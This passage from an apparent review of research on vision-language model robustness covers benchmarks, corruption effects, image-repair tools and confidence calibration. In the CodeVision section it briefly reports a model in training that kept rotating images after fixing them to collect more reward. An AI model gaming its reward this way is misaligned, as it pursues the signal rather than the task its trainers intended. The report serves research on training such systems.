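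Li and colleagues also adapted the models during testing, without labels. Their method, REST, raised BLIP's average on corrupted MSCOCO photos from 45.0% to 60.5%, and its score under zoom blur from 8.4% to 37.7%. Several methods borrowed from classification made retrieval worse. One of them, Tent, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, as test-time prompt tuning does. When successive photos had different corruptions, Tent cut Recall@1 from 45.0% to 12.8%, probably because the top-ranked caption for a corrupted photo is often wrong. REST helped less on the fashion queries, raising the average from 32.8% to 34.9%.

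### Video retrieval and hubs

Video can be perturbed in ways that a single image cannot. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, used 12 such perturbations at five severities, including blur that follows motion, a patch that tracks and hides the main object, clips spliced in from other videos, and scrambled order.

At the highest severity, CLIP4Clip, a video model built on CLIP, had an average Recall@1 of 17.0% on the MSRVTT dataset. Recall@1 was 4.8% under style transfer and 5.2% under defocus, but 32.8% when the frames were scrambled. The score on scrambled frames may not show robustness, because order has little effect on a model that largely averages its frames. Among perturbations to the text queries, character errors again did the most harm, leaving Recall@1 at 11–22%, compared with 38–42% after sentence rewrites.

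Zhang and colleagues trace much of the failure to hubs, gallery items that appear near the top for a great many queries. They count

N₁₅(y) = number of queries for which item y is among the first 15 results

Each query returns 15 items, so every extra appearance of a hub, an item that many queries retrieve, displaces another item. With clean videos, appearances were spread fairly evenly across items, but with noisy ones a few items dominated. Bao and colleagues measured an embedding variance collapse in corrupted images, which would produce this pattern because queries whose vectors lie close together share the same nearest neighbors.

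The proposed remedy, HAT-VTR, keeps a record of recent queries, lowers the scores of items that have been popular, and updates the query encoder. It raised CLIP4Clip's average from 17.0% to 26.2%. Two other results support the diagnosis. In a separate test of the method's parts, lowering the scores in the final ranking added 2.2 of the 2.5 points gained by the whole hub correction. The method also helped little with scrambled videos (33.1%), where hubs were a smaller problem.

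Hubs also occur with undamaged queries. On ordinary MSRVTT videos, the method raised the Recall@1 of a CLIP model that hadn't been trained on video from 26.5% to 35.4%, so part of the gain under perturbation is probably a general improvement in ranking. The method also needs a stream of other people's queries, which a single user's search doesn't provide.

### A photo and a short question

*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulates the common practice of photographing something with a phone and asking what it is. It has 1,145 queries, each an image with a short question such as "What kind of plant is this?", and a gallery of 9,085 captioned images. The images come from the web, and a program adds the faults of phone photos, so the benchmark contains no real phone snapshots.

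The test covers 45 image conditions (15 perturbations at three severities) and eight text conditions. The image perturbations include watermarks, interface elements, cropping, blur and tilted perspective. Annotators judged about 34,000 query-candidate pairs. The gallery contains correct items, on average 4.8 per query, and similar but incorrect ones, such as another flower of similar shape. It excludes easy wrong answers, so scores depend more on fine distinctions than they would in ordinary search.

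Chen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that image faults did the most harm. A model's accuracy on clean data did not reliably predict how well it withstood these faults. Text errors affected searches by text alone but barely affected searches that combined an image and a question. The combined systems seem robust to text errors largely because they make little use of the text.

Adding the question often made clean retrieval worse than using the image alone. For models with separate encoders, the combined score is

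s = ½ (image similarity + text similarity)

Suppose a photo shows cherry blossom and the question is "What flower is this?" A cherry-blossom item has an image similarity of 0.80 and a text similarity of 0.50, while a magnolia item has 0.74 and 0.58 (invented figures). Image similarity alone would rank cherry blossom first, but the average is 0.65 for cherry blossom and 0.66 for magnolia, so magnolia ranks first. The question applies equally to both flowers, and the small difference in text similarity comes from the wording of their captions.

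SnapBench's design makes this outcome likely. A language model wrote the questions, and automatic checks rejected any that contained a brand, a person's name or too specific a category. A user who asks "Is this a Yoshino cherry?" supplies information that these questions deliberately omit. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose MOOR, which estimates how reliable the image and text scores are for each query and weights them accordingly. It improves on fixed weights, which suggests that the problem is partly how the systems combine the two scores.

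When both the image and the question were damaged, performance dropped by a different amount than expected from testing each separately. A benchmark that perturbs one input at a time, as Qiu and colleagues' does, can therefore give a wrong estimate of how well a model handles a blurry photo with a misspelled question.

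## Answering questions about corrupted images

A generative vision-language model such as LLaVA writes its own answer, whereas a search engine can only return items from its gallery. The model will write an answer even when the image is unreadable, because a language model can guess many answers from the wording of the question. A robustness test therefore has to separate the answers that depend on the image from those the model would have given without it.

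### Joining an image encoder to a language model

A LLaVA model processes an image and a question in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder splits the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels has 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. A small network called the projector converts each patch vector into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words.
3. The language model takes in the converted vectors along with the words of the question, and writes an answer one piece at a time.

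Developers usually leave the image encoder frozen and train the projector and the language model on images with questions and answers.

As in CLIP, the encoder processes the image without access to the question, so the language model can't recover details that the encoder has lost to blur. But the language model receives the separate patch vectors instead of one vector for the whole image, and can use whichever are relevant to the question.

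### CLIP against LLaVA on the same images

Tu and colleagues tested whether the language model makes up for weaknesses in CLIP's classifications. They used ImageNet-D, a set of generated images showing familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. They combined two encoders (CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP) with three language models (Mistral, Llama 2 and Vicuna) into six LLaVA models, and compared these with the encoders alone as zero-shot classifiers.

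Each image came with four options: the true class and the three wrong classes to which a separate selection model gave the highest confidence. When CLIP ViT-L/14 selected the options for the background images, CLIP itself scored 14%, and LLaVA, using the same encoder with Vicuna, scored 57%.

Most of CLIP's low score follows from the way the options were selected. Suppose an image shows a backpack, but CLIP scores "mailbag" highest. "Mailbag" will be among the three wrong options, so CLIP will choose it again. With the same prompts, CLIP can get the four-way question right only when it would have picked the right class from the full list, so having fewer options doesn't make the test any easier for it. LLaVA doesn't have this handicap because the options target CLIP's errors, not LLaVA's.

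The results for the material images show how much depends on the selection model (accuracy in percent):

| Wrong options selected by | CLIP alone | LLaVA, CLIP and Vicuna | SigLIP alone | LLaVA, SigLIP and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92 | 89 | 96 | 90 |
| SigLIP | 24 | 48 | 61 | 48 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14 | 45 | 67 | 52 |

When a ResNet-50 selects the options, both encoders do slightly better alone than with Vicuna. SigLIP alone also beats all three of its LLaVA versions on every option list and image type, including the list built from SigLIP's own errors.

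The last result contradicts the text of the paper. Tu and colleagues write that when the options are difficult for SigLIP, LLaVA improves accuracy by over 20% on all three types of image. In their table, SigLIP alone scores 65%, 61% and 61% on those options, while the best LLaVA model using SigLIP scores 60%, 48% and 46%. The same part of the table shows a gain of over 20 points for the CLIP encoder with Vicuna (from 23% to 57% on backgrounds, for example), so the sentence probably names the wrong encoder. Only the results for CLIP ViT-L/14 therefore support their broader conclusion that a language model helps when the encoder struggles.

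Still, on the options selected by CLIP, the two encoders are 53 points apart on material images when used alone, but only seven points apart when each is joined to Vicuna. CLIP's patch vectors must therefore contain much information about the object that CLIP doesn't use in its single comparison with the class names. The choice of language model also matters. With the CLIP encoder and background images, Mistral reached 37%, Llama 2 49% and Vicuna 57%.

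The order of the answer options may have inflated LLaVA's results. The prompt template printed in the paper lists the true class as option A. If the tests kept that order, a model biased towards answering "A" would score higher. CLIP could not benefit in this way because it scores each class separately.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

ImageNet-D changes what is in the picture. The broadest test of damage to the picture itself is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The main results concern nine of these models, which had to reply with only the letter of an option.

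Saxena and colleagues altered images with 49 transformations. Forty-two have three severities and seven, such as flips, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Only the image changes, and every model receives the same altered images. The questions come from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has exam questions with ten options in subjects from art to pharmacy. To keep the work manageable, they used a fifth of each benchmark, or 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

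They also ran every question without its image. This gives the visual gain,

visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy without an image

Having the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, answered 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the image and 24.4% without it, so most of its score did not depend on the image. Random guessing would give about 10%.

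A corruption can't do much harm to answers that never depended on the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the visual gain:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / visual gain

Flipping the image vertically lowers the MMBench score by 10.3 points, which is 22% of the 46.7 points the model gains from having the image. On MMMU-Pro the same flip lowers the score by only 4.2 points, but that is 35% of the 11.9 points gained from the image. A loss of 100% would mean the model does no better than it would with no image.

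The division also shows a weakness of relative robustness, the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps, which many other studies report. A model can keep much of its clean accuracy without seeing the image at all. With no image, Qwen3-VL-4B would keep 77% of its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro and 45% on MMBench.

### Which transformations do the most harm

These are average losses over the nine models, in percentage points. The shares of visual gain are calculated from the averages.

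| Transformation | MMBench, loss | Share of visual gain | MMMU-Pro, loss | Share of visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling by a factor of 6 | 30.7 | 66% | 8.7 | 73% |
| Strong elastic distortion | 25.3 | 54% | 8.6 | 72% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Color inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |
| Glass blur, lowest severity | 8.1 | 17% | 5.5 | 46% |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 15% | 3.6 | 30% |
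| Grayscale | 3.2 | 7% | 0.4 | 3% |

Molmo2-8B had the largest single loss, 33.9 points under upsampling. Cutting brightness to a tenth lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, and heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point.

Most corruption settings did little harm. The average loss on MMBench over all 133 settings ranged from about 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B to 3.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. Within the Qwen family, robustness did not consistently increase with size. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.2% of its visual gain, compared with 3.9% for the 4-billion version and 3.5% for the 30-billion version. Differences between families were larger. Strong shot noise lowered scores by over 12 points for Gemma and InternVL, but by only five or six for Qwen and Molmo.

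Saxena and colleagues also report mean corruption error, but here it mostly reflects clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63% as many errors as the reference model on clean images, and its mean corruption error is 62.9%.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect that the fragility comes from dividing images into patches. A glass blur or an elastic distortion moves pixels within and between patches, so the encoder receives patches unlike those in its training images, whereas darkening leaves the pixels in place. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have, for instance, run the same corruptions on a model with a convolutional encoder.

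### Is mild glass blur mild?

The comparison between glass blur and brightness supports the paper's claim that the visible severity of a corruption is a poor predictor of its difficulty for a model. But the paper sets "low" and "high" separately for each transformation and reports no human ratings, so a low setting of one can't be compared directly with a high setting of another.

Glass blur is unusual because the loss shrinks as severity rises. For the Qwen models it fell from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 and then 4.1, and for InternVL from 9.8 to 8.3 and then 7.1. Glass blur normally shuffles neighbouring pixels and also smooths the image, but the only setting Saxena and colleagues list is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the shuffling stays the same at all three severities, the extra smoothing may hide some of it, and the "low" version would be the most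 damaged.

The upsampling result is more puzzling. Enlarging a photo by interpolation discards nothing, and shrinking it again nearly restores the original. Shrinking a photo to 15% of its width and height discards about 98% of the pixels, yet it lowered the model families' scores by only 5 to 10 points. The 30-point drop from enlargement must have some other cause. One possibility is that the program cropped the enlarged image to its original dimensions, which at a factor of 6 would leave a thirty-sixth of the scene. Another is that the enlarged images exceeded some limit in the models' preprocessing. The paper gives only the scale factor and the word "interpolation". Until someone checks the code, this drop, the largest in the benchmark, is weak evidence that interpolation artifacts confuse the models.

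### When the transformation changes the answer

A corruption test assumes that corrupting an image doesn't change the right answer. That assumption is safe for a photo labelled "dog" but can fail for questions about position or color. If the answer to "Which side of the table is the cup on?" is "left", a horizontal flip moves the cup to the right, and a model that correctly answers "right" is marked wrong. Color inversion likewise changes the correct answer to "What color is the car?", and grayscale makes that question impossible to answer.

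Image style had the largest average loss of any MMBench category, at 5.3 points. Some of the answers counted as wrong could be correct, because an inverted or posterized photo no longer looks like an ordinary photo.

Color inversion lowers scores by ten points on MMBench and one point on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues attribute this gap to a difference between perception and reasoning, but part of it may arise because MMBench has more questions whose answers depend on color. Having people answer the transformed questions would show how much of the loss is due to the models rather than to questions the transformation made invalid. A cheaper fix would be to remove questions about position before flipping images and questions about color before inverting them.

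### How much is sampling error?

The large losses are far too big to be due to chance. A vertical flip turned 12.4% of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right, a net loss of 10.4 points. For one model answering 869 questions, the standard error of that loss is about 1.2 points. Averaging over nine models reduces the error less than nine independent samples would, because the models all answer the same questions.

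The result on MMMU-Pro is less certain. The flip changed 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right, so the standard error for one model is about 1.5 points with 532 questions. The real number of questions may be smaller, because every clean accuracy in the main table is a multiple of 1/324 after rounding (31.5% is 102 of 324, for example), which fits about 324 scored questions better than 532. With 324 questions, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, nearly half of the average loss.

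This undermines some of the more striking claims, such as that corruption improved Qwen3-VL-4B's performance on MMMU-Pro. The model's average relative corruption error was −6.8%, and its visual gain is 7.1 points, so the improvement is half a point, or about two questions. All 133 losses are measured from the same clean score, so if chance lowered that score slightly, most corruptions would seem to help, as 74% did for this model.

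Saxena and colleagues also call two corruptions "truly adversarial" because their relative error for the same model exceeded 100%. The losses were 7.4 points and the visual gain was 7.1 points, a difference of about one question.

Noise also inflates their measure of how often severity and difficulty disagree. They count a violation whenever a higher severity reduces accuracy less than a lower one, and found this in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, chance would produce a violation in five of six cases, ignoring ties. With small real effects and a few hundred questions, MMMU-Pro should show many violations even if every corruption truly gets harder as severity rises.

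### Compressed models

To run a model on a phone or robot, people often train a smaller one or quantise a large one, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stored in 4 bits per weight, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters and is stored in 16 bits per weight. Erol moderately blurred 100 images on which both models had answered correctly, and each model's accuracy fell to 97%.

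Both models lost three questions, but their true losses could differ widely because the 95% interval for each runs from 0 to 7 points. Images that both models get right are also likely to be easy, so blur is less likely to cause errors on them.

Erol then ran two more versions on the same 100 images:

| Model | Bits per weight | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100 | 97 |
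| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81 | 77 |

In the middle rows, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions did equally well on the blurred images. The 4-bit version lost three points from blur and the 16-bit version lost none, and Erol takes this as a sign that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. But the 4-bit version started at 100 only because Erol had selected images that it got right, which did not guarantee the 16-bit version a perfect starting score. A fair test would select images without looking at either version's answers.

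The two original models differed much more when Erol changed the question instead of the image. For 100 captioned photos, Erol asked whether it was true that an object visible in the picture was *not* shown. Qwen correctly answered "no" 86 times, and SmolVLM2 never did. This looks like a language failure or a habit of answering "yes", and a blur test would miss it. SmolVLM2, the smaller model, wasn't worse at every kind of negation. In one test on another question set, a reply counted as correct if it left out the model's original answer. SmolVLM2 succeeded 94% of the time, against 47% for Qwen. When the reply had to contain something different from the original answer, SmolVLM2 scored 39% and Qwen 100%.

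### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons at length before answering might use the legible parts of an image to work out the rest, or it might base its reasoning on something it misread. Saxena and colleagues tested two Qwen3-VL models in three modes: answering directly, writing out steps when prompted (chain of thought), and using a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and averaged over the 133 corruption settings. The corrupted averages are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy losses.

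| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | MMBench, corrupted | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 86.9 | 84.4 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| 4B, thinking | 89.3 | 87.5 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2 | 87.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| 8B, chain of thought | 89.6 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 38.9 |
| 8B, thinking | 91.1 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.2 |

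On MMMU-Pro, the thinking versions lose more accuracy to corruption than the direct ones, but they start so far ahead that they remain 9 to 12 points better, so they are the better choice for a blurry exam question. If their extra accuracy comes from making better use of the image, we would expect corruption to reduce it more. Their visual gain would show whether it does, but Saxena and colleagues report that measure only for direct answers. On MMBench, where the questions need less reasoning, the thinking versions are at most a point better, and prompting for reasoning makes results slightly worse.

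Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, found much the same with 20 kinds of corruption and eight benchmarks. They compared each reasoning model with the base model it was built from. The two usually kept similar shares of their accuracy on clean images and failed on many of the same images. On the six general benchmarks, corruption lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 74.9% to 63.9% and its thinking version's from 79.9% to 66.1%.

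The paper that introduces Distract-Bench focuses mainly on a different kind of damage. The benchmark keeps each image clear and adds something true but irrelevant, such as an extra label or figure beside a geometry problem. Experts wrote 100 examples by hand. A language model used these as patterns to write editing instructions for other images, an image generator carried them out, and people checked every result. Of 800 source questions, 506 were kept, each with a distraction that was plausible, correct and irrelevant to the answer.

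| Model | Clean (%) | With distraction (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4 | 61.3–75.3 | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

Distractions hurt all six reasoning models more than their base models, by an average of 5.0 percentage points of relative robustness. Sun and colleagues also applied ordinary corruptions to the same 506 questions, and the reasoning models were then slightly more robust than the base models, by an average of 1.3 points. The larger loss under distractions therefore doesn't come from an unusual choice of questions.

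The differences within single pairs are small. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference between losing 1.2 and 4.0 points is only 14 questions. The result is still fairly convincing because the difference is in the same direction in all six pairs, though five share one base model. The reasoning model MMR1 lost more than its base but still finished with a higher score, 75.3% against 73.7%, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is a bad idea for cluttered images.

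Sun and colleagues argue that distractions cause errors by entering the chain of reasoning. To test this, they checked how often the written answers mention the added item. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. This fits their account, but it would also happen if models searched for more clues on questions that are hard for them. Qwen3-VL-8B gave wrong answers that mention the distraction on 8.3% of the questions (about 42), but adding distractions reduced its number of correct answers by only six. It would probably have missed most of those 42 anyway. Comparing each model's reasoning on the same question with and without the distraction would test the explanation better than counting mentions.

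### A test that includes commercial models

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) applied blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation to chemistry and mathematics questions. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. On the easier of the two chemistry sets, GPT-4.1's score fell from 85.1% to 80.3% on average, Gemini's from 58.0% to 53.5% and Claude's from 58.5% to 43.6%. The open Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher than all three and lost less, falling from 87.2% to 84.2%.

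On the harder chemistry set, Claude scored 0% with clean images but 13.6% after large parts of the images had been cut away. It also did better on the easier set with partial images (68.7%) than with whole ones. Removing much of a diagram shouldn't make the questions easier, so these scores don't show that Claude is unusually fragile.

The scoring is a more likely cause. An answer counted only if the program could extract exactly the right letter or letters, so a model that replies in an unexpected format scores zero. Rehman and Shafique rule out an implementation error because repeated runs gave the same result, but those runs used the same prompt and extraction program, so a formatting failure would recur just as a chemistry failure would.

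The question sets are also tiny. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with 94 questions in the easier chemistry set and 46 in the harder one, so GPT-4.1's score of 21.7% on the harder set with clean images would be ten correct answers. No whole number of correct answers out of 94 gives Gemini's 58.0% on the easier set, so it may have answered a different selection of questions. Anyone comparing these models on corrupted images should read the raw replies first.

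### Repairing the image first

Many systems can now run code on an image before they answer, for example to enlarge or rotate it. Whether this helps depends on whether the damage is reversible. A flipped image can be restored exactly by flipping it again, but blur and cropping permanently remove information.

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, tested rotations and flips on OCRBench, a set of questions about reading text. These questions mostly avoid the problem with flips on MMBench, because a mirrored sign still has the same words on it. Accuracy is in percent:

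| Model | Original | Rotated 180° | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 67.9 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 86.6 | 64.3 | 35.1 | 13.8 |
| CodeVision-32B | 87.8 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 68.3 |

Vertical flips are especially hard because they leave text both upside down and mirrored. Even the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B loses 73 points, so extended reasoning alone does not solve the problem.

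Guo and colleagues created CodeVision-32B by training the same Qwen model to write code that corrects the image. They first trained it on about 5,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and use of the tool each image required. Without penalties for unnecessary steps, a model in training would sometimes rotate an image upright and then keep rotating it for more reward.

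The gain is large, 55 points on vertical flips, but the training used the same five rotations and flips as the test. The result shows that a model can learn to undo these particular changes. People can tell that a page is upside down without practice, and Guo and colleagues found that people identified all five changes perfectly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly.

Repair is less promising when the damage can't be undone. *Fix Before Search* (2026) measured how much a near-ideal choice of tools would recover when a system must repair a photo before searching with it. These repairs helped a great deal with rotations and flips but little with poor image quality. Some faults had done little harm to begin with, cropped parts could not be restored, and programs that remove noise or blur also remove some real detail. Models without special training often picked the wrong tool or settings,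 and for some kinds of fault a few did worse than if they had left the photo alone.

Other work builds the repair into the model. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a model to identify the type and strength of the damage and to reason about its effects before answering. *Robust-U1* (2026) trains a model to generate a restored version of the image and then answer from both versions, so the original evidence is still available if the restored version contains false details.

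Improving the input may not be enough to restore accuracy, though. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) separates repairing the image features from adapting the part of the model that processes them, and tests both on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Over 15 combinations of corruption and severity, accuracy averages 58.9% both with no remedy and with repaired features. Adapting that part of the model raises it to 59.6% without the repair and 59.7% with it. But most of the corruptions reduced accuracy only slightly, so there was little to recover. Accuracy on underexposed images was even slightly higher at the strongest severity than at the weakest.

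### Image tools in the newest commercial models

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows in detail how the commercial models of late 2026 use image tools. It has 161 questions about scientific images, such as estimating the weight of a protein from its position on a gel. The models can run code and inspect the image as often as they like. They answer each question three times and get credit only if all three answers are correct. The images are not deliberately corrupted, so the scores don't measure robustness, but many of the details are small or faint.

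Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest at 64%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Models that inspected the images more were not reliably more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same (60% and 59%), though Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. On the protein question, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines over it, and answered incorrectly, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it.

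Over the three repeats, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times. Most corruption tests run each question once per setting, so they can't detect this inconsistency. If a model's answers vary this much on unchanged images, some of the answers that change under blur would have changed without it. Repeating the clean questions would show how many.

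## Confidence and unfamiliar inputs in generative models

Before calculating expected calibration error (ECE) for a generative model, an evaluator has to decide which number counts as the model's confidence and which answers count as correct. CLIP already gives a probability for every class on a fixed list, which can be used as its confidence. A generative model writes text, and "a dog", "dog" and "it's a beagle" may all be right answers to one question. One possible measure of its confidence is how often it repeats its answer to the same question.

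### Token probabilities, agreement and stated percentages

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can rescale the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one, and ECE then means much the same as it does for CLIP.

For a written answer, the evaluator has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Erol uses the geometric mean,

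confidence = exp( (1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

so tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62. This number describes the wording as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives 50% to "a dog", 40% to "dog" and 10% to "a wolf". It favors a dog with 90% probability, but the sentence it writes has only 50%. ECE then compares how predictable the wording was with how often the grader accepts the answer.

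Both the confidence score and the judgement of correctness can be unreliable. On open questions about photos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a nearly constant confidence of 0.999 but was right 55.6% of the time. SmolVLM2-500M was underconfident when writing captions, with an ECE of 43.1%. Part of that error comes from the method, because Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference, and long captions contain improbable words that lower the mean token probability. In tests of text-only models, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that token probabilities worked best for multiple choice but mostly reflected fluency in free-form answers, with an ECE of 53.7%.

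Another approach is to sample several answers and measure their agreement. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. If six of ten answers mean "dog", three "wolf" and one "fox", the largest group gives a confidence of 60%, and the entropy over the groups is 0.90 nats. ECE can then measure whether answers with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten samples.

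Entropy isn't a percentage, so an evaluator has to rescale it before computing ECE, and the result depends on the rescaling as well as on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) maps the lowest and highest scores in a small unlabelled sample to the ends of the scale. The paper's own agreement score had an ECE of 7.0% on image-text datasets with this method, and 2.9% when the rescaling used labelled answers.

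Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLM-UQBench* whether uncertainty scores separate poor photos taken by blind users from clear ones. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they found that some scores that seemed to detect poor photos well may rely on answer length. When the researchers deliberately degraded the inputs, changes in the scores were only weakly related to whether a right answer became wrong.

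The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the percentage is itself generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

### When the measures disagree

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared token and stated confidence for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. All figures are percentages.

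| Model and benchmark | Token ECE | Token AUROC | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 91.3 | 6.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 74.0 | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 90.4 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3 | 68.3 | 29.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 35.5 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 72.0 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its token confidence on MMBench and MMStar, but its token confidence was a much better indicator of which answers were wrong. Token confidence had the higher AUROC for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are much harder, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for several open models, including Qwen. Dang and colleagues assigned a confidence of 50% whenever a model left the number out, so the stated figures partly measure whether the model followed the format.

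Their most alarming result is probably an error. GPT-4o had a token ECE of 54.9% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the task. But their precision-recall figures imply that GPT-4o answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 82% correctly. A mistake in matching answers to options is a more likely cause than poor calibration.

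### Does confidence fall when images get worse?

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus with noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities. They asked 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 that required counting, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

Accuracy fell as severity rose, but stated confidence fell much less, so expected calibration error (ECE) increased. In one example, GPT-4V spotted a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With some noise added, it answered that nothing was unusual, again with 95% confidence. For the counting questions, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. Most of the time, fewer than 25% of these ranges contained it.

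These models are old, and token probabilities weren't available for them. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured both kinds of confidence in two small open models. The test used 100 food photos with four options each, first clean and then with six kinds of phone-camera fault at three severities. These are results for Qwen2-VL-2B:

| Condition | Wrong answers out of about 100 | Stated AUROC | Token AUROC |
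|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Resampling, strongest | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, middle | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Glare, strongest | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, strongest | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On the darkest photos, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and token confidence by 5.7. The other model, SmolVLM, had its accuracy fall from 97% to 42%, and its token confidence also became nearly useless for finding errors. People may not be able to identify the food in some of these photos either, but a model that can't identify it should have a confidence near 25%, not 87%.

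Ferdous concludes that token probability is the better signal except in severe darkness, but the evidence is weaker than the confidence intervals suggest. The clean result depends on a single wrong answer, and so do two of the three other conditions that Ferdous calls statistically robust or nearly so. The middle rows are more convincing because they contain more errors and all point the same way.

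Temperature scaling worsened calibration on dark photos, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 65.0% to 75.6%. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photos, stating about 90% confidence when it was right 99% of the time, so the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised confidence everywhere. It turns a stated 87% into about 98%, further from the 22% accuracy on dark photos. When confidence is nearly constant, ECE is the difference between that constant and the accuracy.

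*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) therefore adds a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.

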